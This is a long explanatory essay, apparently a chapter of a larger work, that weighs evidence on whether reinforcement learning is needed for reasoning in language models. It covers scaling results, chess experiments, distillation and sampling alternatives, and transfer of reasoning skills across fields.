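In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which was close to a test of scaling alone. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* distinguishes two paradigms that the company scales: unsupervised learning (its term for learning from text without labels) and chain-of-thought reasoning. GPT-4.5 was the company's largest chat model at the time, and *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) credits its improvements to more unsupervised learning "without reasoning". OpenAI's published scores compare it with the older GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model, at its "high" setting.

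| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Knowledge questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |

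GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every row. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, makes the claim in the title of The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 is proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm*, and says the model performs as one would expect from the next order of magnitude. But GPT-4.5 closed only about a third of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini on competition mathematics, and about two-thirds on science questions. On freelance jobs, it did three times as well as o3-mini. More pretraining seems to help most on tasks that need broad knowledge and least on those that need long calculations.

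The comparison isn't clean. GPT-4.5 was not a base model, since it was fine-tuned after pretraining, and o3-mini's long chains of thought used more computing power per answer. A better test would keep the base model the same. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that OpenAI in effect ran this test when trouble with pretraining led it to use GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of gains came from what happened after pretraining.

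Other companies relied more on pretraining. Kourabi and Patel write that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained a lot from it, and that Google probably used less than 5% as much computing power for the later training of Gemini 2.5 Pro as for its pretraining. This shows that a strong reasoning model can be built with relatively little RL, but not that it can be built without any, because Google also used RL to teach Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason.

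### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Another way to judge what scale can do is to test models without letting them write out their reasoning. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, December 2025) applied METR's method to easy mathematics problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes, meaning that it was estimated to solve half of the problems that take people that long. This horizon had been doubling about every nine months across models.

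If it doubled every nine months, a time horizon of 3.5 minutes would take more than five years to reach an eight-hour working day. Ordinary time horizons have grown about three times as fast, doubling every 89 days since 2024, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Growth may have sped up since then. By September 2026 the same trend would give a horizon of seven to eight minutes, whereas the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 15 to 40 minutes. But that estimate comes from a different set of tasks, so the two figures are hard to compare.

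These horizons support both sides. Models can clearly do more and more without writing out steps, and Pachocki attributes part of this to better pretraining. If a language model could do a day's work without written steps, RL for chains of thought would seem much less necessary. However, these models have also had RL, which may have improved their immediate answers too. The horizons may also underestimate what pretraining alone can achieve, because a base model can write out its steps.

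### Whether progress sped up in 2024

If RL for reasoning adds something that scale did not already provide, progress should have sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, tested this on four measures of ability in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

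Progress had clearly sped up on three of the measures: Epoch AI's own index of capabilities, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

The fourth measure used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models have to solve in five attempts without outside tools. A single straight line predicted progress best, so there was no sign of a speed-up. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their RL at this kind of work, but a speed-up would also be hard to detect because only about a year of data came from before the reasoning models.

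The timing fits premise 3 well, but it can't isolate the effect of RL, because companies began to use more RL, let models write longer chains of thought and spend more computing power on each answer at about the same time. Several curves that speed up gradually also predicted the results well, so there may not have been a sharp break. The three measures also mostly cover mathematics and programming, where RL is easiest to apply. Models without RL for reasoning kept improving, though more slowly, so the finding doesn't mean that pretraining had stopped working. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted large returns in 2026 from an increase in training that would probably be mostly pretraining.

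### An experiment with chess models

Companies change many things at once from one model to the next. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied pretraining and RL separately. They chose chess because small models can learn to play reasonably well and a program can check every move.

Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess. They then trained the models to imitate worked examples, each with a chain of thought that listed several ways the game might continue, followed by the best one. The chains consisted entirely of chess moves. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move of the solution was right. They ran this last stage on 36 combinations of model size and amount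 of pretraining, using models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters.

RL raised pass@1, but the result depended heavily on the pretraining. The better a model had predicted human moves before RL, the more puzzles it solved afterwards. After a small amount of RL, the rank correlation between loss and puzzle score was −0.93, and after a large amount it was −0.99, where −1 would mean that the loss put all the models in exactly the right order. Models that had seen more games also improved faster during RL. Shen and colleagues combined these findings in one formula:

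score = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − 20)

- C is the computing power for RL, in arithmetic operations.
- f(L) is the predicted score after 10^20 operations of RL. It depends only on the pretraining loss L.
- g(N, T) is the number of points that each tenfold increase in RL adds. It grows with the number of pretraining tokens T and, more weakly, with the number of parameters N.

The formula predicted each run from the other 35 with a typical error of about two percentage points. When all the runs of the largest model were left out, the typical error was about five points.

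The formula can be used to calculate the best split of a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. RL's best share was about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% where the 680-million-parameter model did. The actual runs showed a similar trend, with the best share for the 20-million-parameter model rising from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. The exact percentages don't matter much, because a fairly wide range of splits scored almost as well, but the whole range shifted towards RL as the budget grew.

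Switching to RL too early worked poorly, because weakly pretrained models gained little from RL and the extra RL did not make up for the worse start. Shen and colleagues trained the 20-million-parameter model with RL for long enough to estimate where its performance would level off. The estimates ranged from 12% of puzzles solved after the worst pretraining to 47% after the best.

This is some of the best evidence on the first half of premise 4, and it counts against pretraining alone as the most efficient route. At every computing budget from that of the 50-million-parameter model to that of the 680-million-parameter model, the best split included RL, and RL's share grew with the budget. But most of the computing power still went to pretraining. When a model had 16 attempts at each puzzle, RL added little for the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of the budget.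 RL helped mainly by making a single attempt more reliable, which is what premise 1 requires.

Shen and colleagues also found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves the model already favoured.

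Sharpening all probabilities by the same rule could not have done this. Suppose a model gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Squaring these and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 78%, 20% and 2%. The order stays the same, so an unlikely move can never become the favourite. Such a rule explained the actual changes only moderately well. After RL, the models also considered more and better moves in their chains of thought, but they still struggled to find continuations longer than five moves.

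*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang et al., 2026) reports a similar mixture in a language model. After RL on mathematics, the average number of different approaches Qwen3-14B used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of its responses took an approach that did not appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Many of these approaches may have been rare in the base model rather than absent, since 16 responses is a small sample.

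The percentages from chess are not a reliable guide to budgeting for a language model, because a chess model needs only 81 different tokens and its loss falls much faster with more data than a language model's does (β is 0.68 instead of 0.28). The largest model also had only a billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of the leading language models. Shen and colleagues did repeat part of the study with a language model of that size, pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. More pretraining again led to better results after RL and faster improvement during it.

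### Better RL or only more of it

If RL is part of how AGI gets built, developers may only need to do more of it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). There seemed to be plenty of room to scale up RL at the time, as they note that R1-Zero's RL used only 3.75% as much computing power as its pretraining.

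They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, C is the computing power spent on RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the computing power that brings half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, which is about what they measured for their best method, RL brings 50% of the possible gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that amount, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Beyond that point, more of the same training can add only about 1% of the possible gain, so a much higher score requires a higher ceiling.

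Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely matched the results of the second half. They could therefore estimate a method's performance ceiling without completing the full run. Some methods that looked better at first had lower ceilings.

Changing the training objective and calculating the model's final layer with more decimal places both raised the ceiling considerably. The second change raised it from 52% to 61% of the test problems. Large RL systems generate attempts with one piece of software and train on them with another, and rounding errors cause the two to compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training objective depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so small errors can seriously harm training. Most other choices, such as how to normalise the advantages,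 mainly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL, which beat the published methods they compared it with. Removing any one component usually made training less efficient but hardly changed the performance ceiling, apparently because the other components partly made up for it.

Besides better methods, longer chains of thought and larger base models can also raise the ceiling. Allowing chains of thought of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but led to better results in the end. A larger base model helped even more. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL computing power, and its ceiling was much higher. Better pretraining also raised the ceiling in the chess experiment. Someone who believes that more computing power of every kind is enough can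 therefore accept that each RL run levels off and still expect RL on the next base model to reach a higher ceiling.

The improvements in ScaleRL are also modest. Khatri and colleagues combined existing techniques rather than inventing a new way to learn. They tested their curves mainly on mathematics problems from the same collection as the training problems, so the results don't show whether the recipe would work for tasks that take days or that no program can check.

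Cheng and colleagues tested such predictions more widely. They trained Qwen3-14B for 200 steps, fitted an S-shaped curve and a log-linear curve to its scores, and then continued to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation used. The two curves were almost the same up to step 200. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while one also trained on programming began to level off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning.

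A small enough part of an S-shaped curve looks log-linear. Cheng and colleagues proved that, under simplified assumptions, a log-linear curve and an S-shaped one are both good approximations of the same training process over a limited range. So when Amodei reports that performance is log-linear in the amount of RL, he may be describing the middle of a curve that levels off later. His observation is good evidence that today's methods still improve with more computing power, but we can't tell from it how close they are to their limit.

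## Ways to get reasoning without reinforcement learning

Premise 4 also fails if some other method can make a language model as reliable as RL does. Several methods come close on standard tests, but most of them rely on a model already trained with RL. A good score is therefore not enough to show that a method can replace RL.

### Copying correct attempts

Like RLVR, rejection fine-tuning needs problems and a way to check the answers. The model makes many attempts, software discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest as if they were worked examples.

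Zelikman, Wu and colleagues used this method in *STaR* (2022), more than two years before OpenAI released o1. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, ten questions with written-out reasoning and had it write its own reasoning for thousands more. They fine-tuned GPT-J on the reasoning that led to correct answers, then used the improved model to write the next round of reasoning. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and had it write reasoning that led there, then removed the answer from the prompt before training on that reasoning.

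On multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the method raised accuracy from 36.6% to 72.5%, or to 68.8% without the hints. GPT-J trained to answer without reasoning first reached 60.0%. On school mathematics, the method raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 10.7%.

Zelikman and colleagues also show that their method approximates a basic form of RL, which changes the weights in the direction

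Σᵢ Rᵢ × ∇ log p(attempt i)

Here Rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and ∇ log p is the change that would make the attempt more likely. The reward is 1 for correct attempts and 0 for wrong ones, so wrong attempts drop out of the sum. GRPO replaces the reward with the advantage, which is negative for wrong attempts, so it learns from them too.

If RL means making attempts, scoring them and learning to repeat those that scored well, rejection fine-tuning is a simple kind of RL. Under that definition, its successes are evidence that models can learn to reason without GRPO, but not that they can do so without RL.

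A model that learns only from successful attempts can still learn bad reasoning. Rejection fine-tuning copies every step of a successful attempt, including the faulty ones, which is why it fell behind GRPO in the experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues. Zelikman and colleagues had the same problem when they made the model's choices more random to get more correct answers. More of the correct answers then came from bad reasoning, and on addition problems the model's written steps turned into nonsense.

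In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) compared rejection fine-tuning with GRPO using Qwen3-4B-Base. Each problem gave a range of whole numbers, some rules for filtering and changing them, and a final operation such as taking the sum. Both methods used the same 100 training problems and 19,200 attempts. GRPO did better. Chaudhry tried nine settings for rejection fine-tuning and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the difference.

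| | All test problems | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 29.0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 69.6% | at most 29.7% |
| GRPO | 78.8% | 58.0% |

Rejection fine-tuning had few correct attempts at hard problems to learn from. Only 595 of the 7,961 correct attempts it trained on came from the hardest third of the training problems. In a related comparison, collecting attempts in three rounds, two of them from the improving model, closed about 30% of the gap. GRPO, by contrast, collects new attempts at each of its 300 steps.

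The base model could already solve 98% of a sample of the test problems within 64 attempts, so GRPO's advantage was reliability. This result comes from only one small model on one artificial task, and Chaudhry cites other studies in which rejection fine-tuning on fresh attempts came close to GRPO.

Developers also combine rejection fine-tuning with RL. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, puts rejection fine-tuning between two stages of RL. The model from the first stage writes several solutions to each question, and another language model rejects those with poor reasoning. A fresh copy of the pretrained model then learns from the rest. This filtering may remove some faulty steps, but the solutions still come from a model trained with RL.

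### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a model trains on another model's solutions instead of its own attempts. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to produce, and did not apply RL to them afterward. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 72.6% of the 2024 AIME, close to o1's 74%. When DeepSeek instead applied RL directly to the same base model for more than 10,000 steps, the model solved only 47.0%, so distillation worked much better than RL for a model of this size.

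Fine-tuning a model to reason doesn't always take many examples. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 questions with solutions from one of Google's reasoning models. Its AIME score rose from about 27% to 50%. A thousand solutions can't contain much new mathematics, so they probably taught the model mainly to use what it had already learned.

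Examples can also teach models to combine steps when RL fails to. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) tested models on writing programs that combine operations. A model fine-tuned only on single-step programs and then trained with GRPO solved at most 1% of two-step tasks, even with 64 attempts at each. Another copy, whose fine-tuning examples included 100 two-step programs, solved 20.4% before any RL. GRPO added about two percentage points, but the gain disappeared when the model had 512 attempts at each task. Abdulsalam and colleagues' models did learn to combine steps through RL, but they had seen long sequences of single steps during pretraining.

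One drawback of ordinary distillation is that the student trains on the teacher's solutions, which rarely contain the student's own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, described in *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025), the student writes the solution and the teacher assesses every token. If the student writes 47 × 6 = 272, the teacher gives 272 a very low probability and 282 a high one, so training can correct the mistake where it occurs, which a single reward at the end can't do. Qwen3's developers compared this approach with RL on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through ordinary distillation.

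| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – |
| RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

The teacher may not need to correct most tokens. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Bouyarmane (2026) trained students on only one or two tokens per solution, about 0.05% of the total. On mathematics, this usually matched or beat training on every token across nine teacher-student pairs. If a few tokens matter this much, it makes sense that an RL-trained model and its base model can prefer the same token at 96% of positions and still differ greatly in accuracy.

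All these results depend on a good teacher, because distillation is very good at passing on an ability, but some earlier model or person has to have it first. The best teachers were trained with RL. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a common recipe in which developers train specialist models with RL and then distil them into a single student, and names DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra as examples.

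### Getting more out of a base model

In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Aayush Karan and Yilun Du draw better solutions from a base model without a teacher, a checker or further training. Their method favours solutions whose full text the model gives a high probability.

This differs from the usual way of making a model less random, which favours the most likely token at each step. Suppose a model begins 60% of its solutions one way and 40% another. The first beginning leads to six equally likely solutions, each with an overall probability of 10%. The second always leads to the same solution, which has a probability of 40%. Raising the probabilities of the two beginnings to the fourth power and rescaling them to add up to 100% makes the first 84% likely. Doing the same to the probabilities of the complete solutions makes the second beginning 98% likely.

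No one can list every solution, so the software starts with a draft, picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favours solutions with high overall probability, and repeats. Karan and Du compared this with GRPO training on mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Test | Base model | Better sampling | GRPO |
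|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 32.9% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 27.8% | 38.9% | 39.9% |

Better sampling nearly matched GRPO on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the GRPO model had not been trained on. This is the best evidence here that other methods can produce RL's gains in reliability. But the method generates roughly nine times as many tokens per answer, and it can't correct a model whose most probable solution is wrong.

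RL had influenced even this base model, because its developers had pretrained it partly on mathematical text generated by an earlier Qwen model that they had trained with GRPO.

Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead changed a base model's internal activity as it wrote. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they identified kinds of step that recur in reasoning models' chains of thought, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a pattern of activity that makes a base model take that step, and added it at suitable moments. In the best case, this closed 91% of the gap between a base model and a reasoning model on mathematics tests, while changing the activity at only 12% of tokens.

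The experiment suggests that the base model can already carry out these steps and mainly lacks the ability to choose when to use them. However, the software relied on a reasoning model to make that choice.

### Reasoning text before RL

Developers now teach models much of their reasoning before RL begins, in a stage after the main pretraining called mid-training. They train the model on large amounts of mathematics, code and reasoning, much of it written by other models. According to 张's account of the September 2026 debate, Millidge said that synthetic reasoning text brings a model 80% of the way to its final state after RL. 张 does not report how this was measured, so the figure is better read as an experienced developer's impression than as an experimental result.

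Published experiments agree that the stage of training matters. In Facebook Research's *Thinking Mid-training*, a model inserted thoughts into ordinary pretraining text to fill in reasoning that the writers had left out. Llama 3 8B trained on this text, then practised writing such thoughts through RL, with a language model as the judge. After a further, standard round of RL, its average accuracy was 3.2 times that of the original model after RL alone. The earlier training therefore added a lot to standard RL, but it also included RL.

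IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI's reasoning power* reports that mid-training changed over 90% of a model's weights and RL only about 5%. It also reports that RL could not replace mid-training but worked much better after it. But the share of weights that change is a poor measure of what a model learns, because small changes to the right weights can have large effects.

Millidge's figure also doesn't show that RL contributes only the remaining 20%, because a model that has had RL is an obvious source of the synthetic text. Li and Golovneva (2026), for example, use a strong, fully trained model to rewrite pretraining text and judge the new model's attempts. If RL taught that strong model to reason, the new one gets some of the benefit before its own RL starts.

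### A model as its own teacher

On-policy self-distillation trains a model without a stronger teacher by using two copies of the model and giving one more information. The student gets only the problem, while the teacher also gets, for example, a worked solution or the record of a long work session. The student attempts the problem, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. Even if the student can't tell whether 47 × 6 is 272 or 282, the teacher can easily pick 282 with the solution in its prompt.

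Siyan Zhao and colleagues tested this on mathematics in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), giving the teacher correct solutions as its extra information. Their method used tokens four to eight times as efficiently as GRPO. It replaced the reward with feedback on every token, but someone still had to supply the solutions.

Patel hopes to use the method where no such solutions exist. In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he points out that the teacher only needs to have learned something useful during the session, so no program has to score the result. This would allow learning from work such as running a business, which RLVR can't easily handle.

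He also notes that once the student makes a mistake, the rest of its attempt follows from that mistake, and the teacher's advice is of little use on a path the teacher would never have taken. The teacher could possibly fix this by rewriting the attempt from the first error onwards. Even if this works, Patel expects RLVR to come first, so the method would build on RL rather than replace it.

### Reasoning without written steps

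In all of these methods, the model reasons in text. A model can also run the same layers several times before it produces a token, which gives it more computation steps without a chain of thought. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues pretrained a 3.5-billion-parameter model whose middle layers repeat this way. Early in training, with 32 repetitions, it solved about five times as many school mathematics problems as an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. It learned this by predicting text, without RL, but each token took far more computing power.

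Another approach feeds the model's internal activity back in as the next input, in place of a word. Shibo Hao and colleagues tried this with GPT-2 in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). They trained it on written solutions, gradually replacing the written steps with this internal activity. The model scored 97% on a logic test that required planning ahead, compared with 77.5% using a written chain of thought, but 34% on school mathematics, compared with 43%.

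Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has only 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer to a puzzle. It solved 45% of the puzzles in a public set from the first version of ARC-AGI, more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and 87% of a set of very hard sudokus. It learned from puzzles with known answers, with no RL, no pretraining on text and no solutions from a larger model.

This shows that multi-step reasoning doesn't inherently need RL. But each version of the network handles only the kind of puzzle it was trained on, and it can't read a question or write a proof. Nobody has shown that repeated layers alone make a general language model as reliable as RL does. Developers could also use RL to train a language model with repeated layers.

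### Whether RL must enter somewhere

A model can become a strong reasoner without going through RL itself. DeepSeek's distilled models nearly matched o1 on the AIME by imitating solutions.

A weaker claim is that RL must be used somewhere, whether to train the model itself, its teacher or the model that wrote its training text. Current practice fits this claim well. Lambert lists the training stages of the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and both include RL. He also estimates that developers now use more computing power for RL than for pretraining, which suggests they know of no substitute that needs less. Microsoft AI (2026) used no text from language models in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1 and tried to remove any that was in the collected data. It then used RL to train the model to reason.

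But the widespread use of RL doesn't prove that it's necessary, because companies have little reason to avoid a method that works. A fair test would need a large model with no RL anywhere in its history, and such models are becoming hard to find. DeepSeek's pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models, and Lambert writes that it is unclear whether a "true base model", with little ability to write chains of thought, still exists.

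The best clean example is Minerva, which Google made in 2022, before ChatGPT, by training its 540-billion-parameter PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, without RL. Minerva solved 34% of a standard set of competition problems, or 50% when it took the most common of many answers. DeepSeek-R1 later solved 97% of a sample from the same set. Some of that difference must come from better pretraining data, longer chains of thought and synthetic text, so Minerva's scores are only a lower limit on what is possible without RL. Nobody has published an experiment showing how much higher a modern model could score without it.

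## Whether reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over to other work

Nearly all the experiments described so far used mathematics, programming or games, because a program can check the results. Premise 5 is that what a model learns on such problems carries over to the rest of cognitive work, most of which a program cannot score.

People who argue about this often mean different things by transfer. Near transfer is improvement on new problems of the same kind, as when practice on 47 × 36 helps with 58 × 23. Far transfer is improvement in another field, such as contract law. A model may also transfer what it learned to longer tasks, such as from three-digit numbers to ten-digit ones, or from work that takes an hour to work that takes a month. Hardly anyone disputes near transfer, since reasoning models regularly solve contest problems that were not in their training. The laboratories'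 bet depends on far transfer and on transfer to longer tasks.

### Training on mathematics alone

The simplest way to look for far transfer is to train a model in one field and test it in others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, using two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one with GRPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They trained the other to imitate correct solutions to the same problems, written by a larger Qwen model. Each score below is the average of four tests.

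| | Base model | Imitation | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Other tasks (reading, common sense, instructions, spotting false claims) | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(The paper prints 60.0% as the RL copy's average for other reasoning, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

On these figures, RL on mathematics helped everywhere, while imitation badly damaged some other skills. But about two-thirds of the RL copy's gain in other reasoning came from ACPBench, a planning test with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The base model scored 10.7% on it and the RL copy 65.4%. Guessing would score above 10.7%, so the base model was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Without ACPBench, the average for other reasoning rises from 36.6% to 46.2% with RL and only to 37.5% with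 imitation.

Imitation may also have done less damage than it seems. The copy trained by imitation scored 2.3% at spotting false claims, a task with two possible answers. A model that had merely lost the skill would score around 50% by guessing.

The remaining gain is nearly 10 percentage points in other reasoning, compared with 26 in mathematics. The RL copy's programming score rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, although its training contained no programming, while the imitating copy's score fell to 21.9%. This is evidence of far transfer, but only from one set of checkable problems to another, because all the tests have answers that software can mark.

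Some of the gain may also have little to do with mathematics. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its score on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did not work on models from other families. Apparently, almost any RL could push this model towards behaviours it already had. Training a third copy of Qwen3-14B-Base with random rewards would show how much of the improvement in science and programming came from learning mathematics.

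Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. Models trained with RL consistently did better than those trained by imitation, whatever their size or family. These models differed in many other ways, so the comparison between the two copies is stronger evidence.

### Fields the model knows little about

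How far a skill transfers seems to depend on what the model learned about the new field in pretraining. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) applied RL to problems from six fields. Training on other fields improved results in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text. Results on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly when the model trained on them directly.

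Chess is a harder test. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 19,000 chess positions. They rewarded each move according to a strong chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after it, so a decent move earned more than a blunder. This graded reward usually worked better than a right-or-wrong reward, which failed completely for two of the models. But all the models levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, while human experts solve 60–80%.

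To find out whether poor reasoning was to blame, Hwang and colleagues first had two of the models imitate 1,000 chains of thought about chess from OpenAI's o3. The models then wrote much fuller analyses but solved no more puzzles after RL, and one did worse. The models seem to have lacked a more basic grasp of chess. When asked for the position after one to five given moves, none of the untrained models ever answered correctly. Positions are easy to get wrong when writing them in chess notation, so the score of zero exaggerates their ignorance. But even the best of them did little better than chance at choosing between two moves.

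Shen and colleagues' chess experiment fits this explanation, because their models reached a higher level through RL when they had been trained on more games beforehand. So good reasoning habits aren't enough in a field the model knows almost nothing about. This is a problem for premise 5, though probably a smaller one for law or management than for chess, because people have written a great deal about both. It is a larger problem for knowledge that nobody writes down, such as how a particular factory deals with its suppliers.

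### A strategy that disappears on harder problems

Even within one kind of problem, a model may not use what it has learned. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and asked it for several inputs that produce a given output. For example, if the function doubles each digit and keeps only the last digit of each result, the output 24 could come from 12, 17, 62 or 67.

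A solver can derive these. The 2 must come from 1 or 6, and the 4 from 2 or 7, so any combination works. Or it can enumerate, trying 00, 01, 02 and so on until one fits. Two digits have only 100 possibilities, but ten digits have 10 billion.

After RL with 18 functions, the model showed near transfer: it solved about 90% of problems with six new functions and used derivation 85% of the time. The training problems had outputs of four to six digits and required two solutions. Accuracy stayed above 80% when problems required three to six solutions. But with longer outputs, or with functions that changed the length of the string, the model used derivation less than half the time. Many attempts ended in loops that listed possible answers until the model ran out of tokens. Accuracy fell to 6% on functions that changed the length.

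The model could still derive answers, and it had not been cheating in training, but it failed to use a good method on the problems that most required it. Pang and Wang could predict its strategy from its internal activity before it had written anything about the function, so it apparently chose an approach without examining the problem.

Surprisingly, the remedy was to make half of the training problems ones with exactly one solution. These problems are no harder than the originals and resemble the hard tests even less, but having a single correct answer gives derivation a clearer advantage over guessing. The model used derivation nearly twice as often on the hard tests, and its accuracy on them rose substantially, although its accuracy on ordinary problems hardly changed. A model trained on three single-solution problems for every original one used derivation even more but was less accurate,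 because it had less practice at finding several solutions and made more mistakes in carrying out the method.

How well reasoning transfers to harder and longer problems depends on which problems the model was trained on, and a company can't judge this from scores on problems similar to those. This supports the view that RL has to improve, because more training on the original mix of problems would have kept rewarding a model that already looked successful.

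Pang and Wang also tested for far transfer on six mathematics benchmarks. The average score rose from 35.1% for the original model to 35.9% after RL on the first mixture and 39.8% on the better one. Most of the second gain came from three contests with only 30 or 40 problems each, where one or two lucky answers can noticeably change the score. On the three larger benchmarks the average rose by about one percentage point, so the digit puzzles taught the model little mathematics.

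### Ord's argument about information

Ord gives a more general reason for doubt in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), which compares how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in RL.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so a model can learn at most about 16 bits from one token of text. It learns less from each token as it gets better at predicting text. Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits per token through most of pretraining.

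In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model has to finish a whole attempt before it learns anything. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits

A pass/fail score gives the model an average of 1 bit of information when its chance of success is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when that chance is 99%. An attempt at a hard mathematics problem takes more than 10,000 tokens, so the model gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that writes a million tokens before anyone scores its work gains at most 0.000001 bits per token.

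R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could provide at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens used to pretrain its base model would provide about 5.5 terabytes, some eight million times as much.

Ord thinks this will lead RL to produce great depth in the subjects companies train on and much less improvement elsewhere. Pretraining taught models about Ming dynasty politics and fan fiction along with whatever their developers cared about, so a better score on one topic usually meant improvement on many others. He compares RL training to DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another, and a program that could beat anyone at Go could not play tic-tac-toe.

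Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits, since a model may not learn everything that a token or a reward could teach it. He adds that developers can give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, and that some information is far more useful than the rest. Learning whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike learning the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website.

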